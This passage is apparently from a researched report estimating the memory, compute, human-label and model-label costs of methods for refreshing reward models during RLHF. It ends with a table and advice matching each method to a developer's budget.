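Co-evolution keeps more models in memory and makes more model calls at each step. Hong and colleagues trained Cooper's policy and reward model, each with about 1.5 billion parameters. They also ran a reference copy of the policy for the KL penalty and an assistant model to write the spoiled answers.

As a rule of thumb, a model in training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter with the common Adam optimiser, and a model that only runs needs 2. This gives the following estimates, which leave out the memory for intermediate calculations:

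| Reward | Models in training | Models only run | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | Policy | Reference copy | 27 GB |
| Frozen reward model | Policy | Reference copy, reward model | 30 GB |
| Cooper | Policy, reward model | Reference copy, assistant | 54 GB |

Training with a frozen reward model requires 16 responses and 16 scores per problem. Cooper also runs rule checks on those responses, generates and checks at least one rewritten answer, and updates the reward model on two responses. This increases generation by only about a sixteenth, plus any retries, but nearly doubles memory use. Hong and colleagues say the overhead of training two models may hinder scaling, but they don't measure it.

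Methods that revise a rubric use their extra compute mainly for calls to other models. Rezaei and colleagues' OnlineRubrics needed about 81,000 calls to o3-mini and as many responses from the comparison policy. The calls would cost about $800 at one cent each, the top of the range that *Balancing the Budget* gives for a model-written annotation. The judge also has to grade the added criteria.

### What human labels cost

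The price of a label depends mainly on how long the comparison takes. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, fewer than 20 trained annotators spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair, which cost $0.10 to $0.70. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so a round of 1,000 would take a third to half of a week.

Long responses take more time to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), just choosing between two long answers to a difficult question took an average of 419 seconds.

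Professional work can take much longer to judge. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared work products from their own occupations, such as reports and spreadsheets, and each comparison took more than an hour on average.

Expert pay varies widely. According to the Swedish news report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (Dagens PS), the recruitment company Mercor pays the experts it supplies to AI laboratories an average of $111 an hour, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports rates of up to $150 an hour for poets, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400 an hour. These figures are what the workers receive, so a laboratory that hires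 through an agency will pay more.

The table applies these figures to a refresh with 1,000 pairs per round. The 7-minute row uses the general rate of $31 an hour, and the expert rows use one hour per reading at $111 an hour.

| Type of comparison | Working hours per round | Labels per round | Labels for four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick choice | 3 to 83 | $100–700 | $400–2,800 |
| Two long responses, 7 minutes | 116 | $3,600 | $14,400 |
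| Expert, one hour | 1,000 | $111,000 | $444,000 |
| Expert, one hour, three readers | 3,000 | $333,000 | $1,332,000 |

If 20 experts each work 20 hours a week and one expert reads each pair, labelling takes two and a half weeks per round, or ten weeks for four rounds. With three readers per pair, four rounds would take 30 weeks. Finding 20 suitable experts may be difficult, as Mercor's chief executive says demand is three to four times what the company can supply. Releasing rented GPUs during the wait would also save money, since sixteen idle GPUs at $2 an hour each cost about $5,400 a week, or 14 times the price of the policy run in Adv-RM.

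Paying three readers to label each training pair is probably poor value. The GDPval experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and ties are ignored, each expert picks the better response about 82 per cent of the time, and a majority of three does so about 92 per cent of the time. The judge can average out independent mistakes over many pairs, so the same budget is better spent on labelling three times as many pairs once each. Extra readers make more sense for the small test set that a developer uses to check the judge.

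Collecting several preference pairs from each reading is cheaper. In the study of long answers, annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked, and a language model rewrote the disliked ones. Each rewrite formed a new preference pair with the original. Each comparison took 455 seconds instead of 419 and produced 10.4 pairs on average instead of one. If the same ratios held for hour-long expert readings, 1,000 pairs would cost about $11,600. But those pairs would come from only 96 comparisons, so they would cover much less of what the policy writes than 1,000 separate comparisons would.

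### When a model supplies the labels

Labels from a language model cost about a cent and arrive almost immediately. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and model-made data bought for the same money. They priced a human pair at $1.30 and a model-made pair at $0.010 for general helpfulness or $0.019 for summaries, including the cost of writing the responses. They then trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

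Model-made data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending, then levelled off. Human data helped little at that level of spending but continued to improve results as spending rose. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 pairs, human data overtook the best model-made result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summaries. Combining the two sources at $13,000 generally did worse than using the better source alone.

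Banerjee and colleagues trained each model once on a fixed dataset, so the results don't show what happens when a judge is trained over many rounds on labels made by a model. A language model also decided which responses won. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with two of the researchers 72 and 76 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other, which was 80 per cent. It may still favour responses that another language model would prefer.

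The saving in money comes with a risk that the judge and the labeller share an error, and buying more labels cannot reduce that risk. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a severe case from a Polish study. A model judge gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, even though it had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. The human examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points. A policy trained on that judge's labels would learn to write confident judgments that a court would reject.

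*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven model graders from five developers with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects. All seven gave lower marks than the assistants on average, by 6 to 48 points out of 100. This shared harshness would do no harm in preference pairs if it were constant, because only the difference between two scores counts, so the order of the projects matters more. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the assistants' average mark but had the lowest correlation with their marks (0.46), while Claude Opus 5.5 marked 41 points too low on average but had the highest (0.74). A developer choosing a labeller should therefore test how it ranks responses, not how close its scores are to human ones.

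Some model labellers agree with a person about as often as a second person does. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, model graders agreed with an engineer on 85 to 86 per cent of individual criteria, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85 per cent. When choosing the better of two attempts, Gemini 4 Argon agreed with the engineer on 14 of 15 pairs and GPT-6 Astra on 9. Fifteen pairs is a very small sample, and the engineers saw the models' verdict wherever the models were unanimous, which could have raised agreement. In GDPval, a trained grader agreed with experts 66 per cent of the time, 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

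Checking model labels for shared error offsets some of the savings from using them. Ten thousand model labels cost $100 at a cent each, but having an expert spend an hour checking each of 100 labels costs $11,100. If the expert agrees with 70 of the 100, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the check can reveal a bad labeller but not a subtle bias.

### Which method suits which budget

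The compute figures in the table come from experiments with models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may have different ratios.

| Approach | New human labels | Extra compute | Delay | Outside evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh in rounds | About 1,000 or more per round | Another policy run per round if the policy restarts | Days to months | Human labels in every round |
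| Continual updates on selected pairs | About a tenth of offline training's, in simulation | More responses per label, but a similar total | A pause per batch, unless labelling overlaps with training | Human labels throughout |
| Adversarial search (Adv-RM) | None, apart from checks | About 3 times ordinary RLHF | About 32 hours for two rounds | Original preference labels and a second reward model |
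| Deliberately damaged responses | None | More judge training | Hours | Knowledge of which changes make a response worse |
| Co-evolution | None | Nearly double the memory in Cooper | Slower steps | Known answers, expert examples or a validator |
| Rubric revision | None, apart from review | Several model calls per prompt | Slower steps, plus any review | A person or reliable sources to confirm the faults |
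| Self-produced labels | None, apart from checks | Extra responses and judge training | Slower steps | A judge that already works well |

For a budget of a few thousand dollars and a task that people can judge in minutes, refreshing the reward model in three or four rounds is the sensible choice. The labels cost about as much as the compute, and they record what people think of the policy's current behavior. If annotators are available throughout the run, continual updates should achieve more on the same budget.

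If an expert needs an hour to read each pair, a full refresh makes sense only when the developer has several hundred thousand dollars and months available. A developer with $10,000 to $50,000 could run Adv-RM for about $900 and spend the rest on 80 to 440 hours of expert time. The experts would check the high-scoring outputs that could be good work and test the final policy.

Co-evolution is the best value for a developer who already has expert answers or can check individual claims cheaply, as RLAC does with far fewer checks than a full review. If the evidence doesn't exist yet, the developer also has to budget for producing it. With less than about $1,000, a developer can afford damaged responses and occasional rubric changes, which deal with known faults. Self-produced labels suit a similar budget if the starting judge is good and the run is short, but a long run also needs money for human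 checks.
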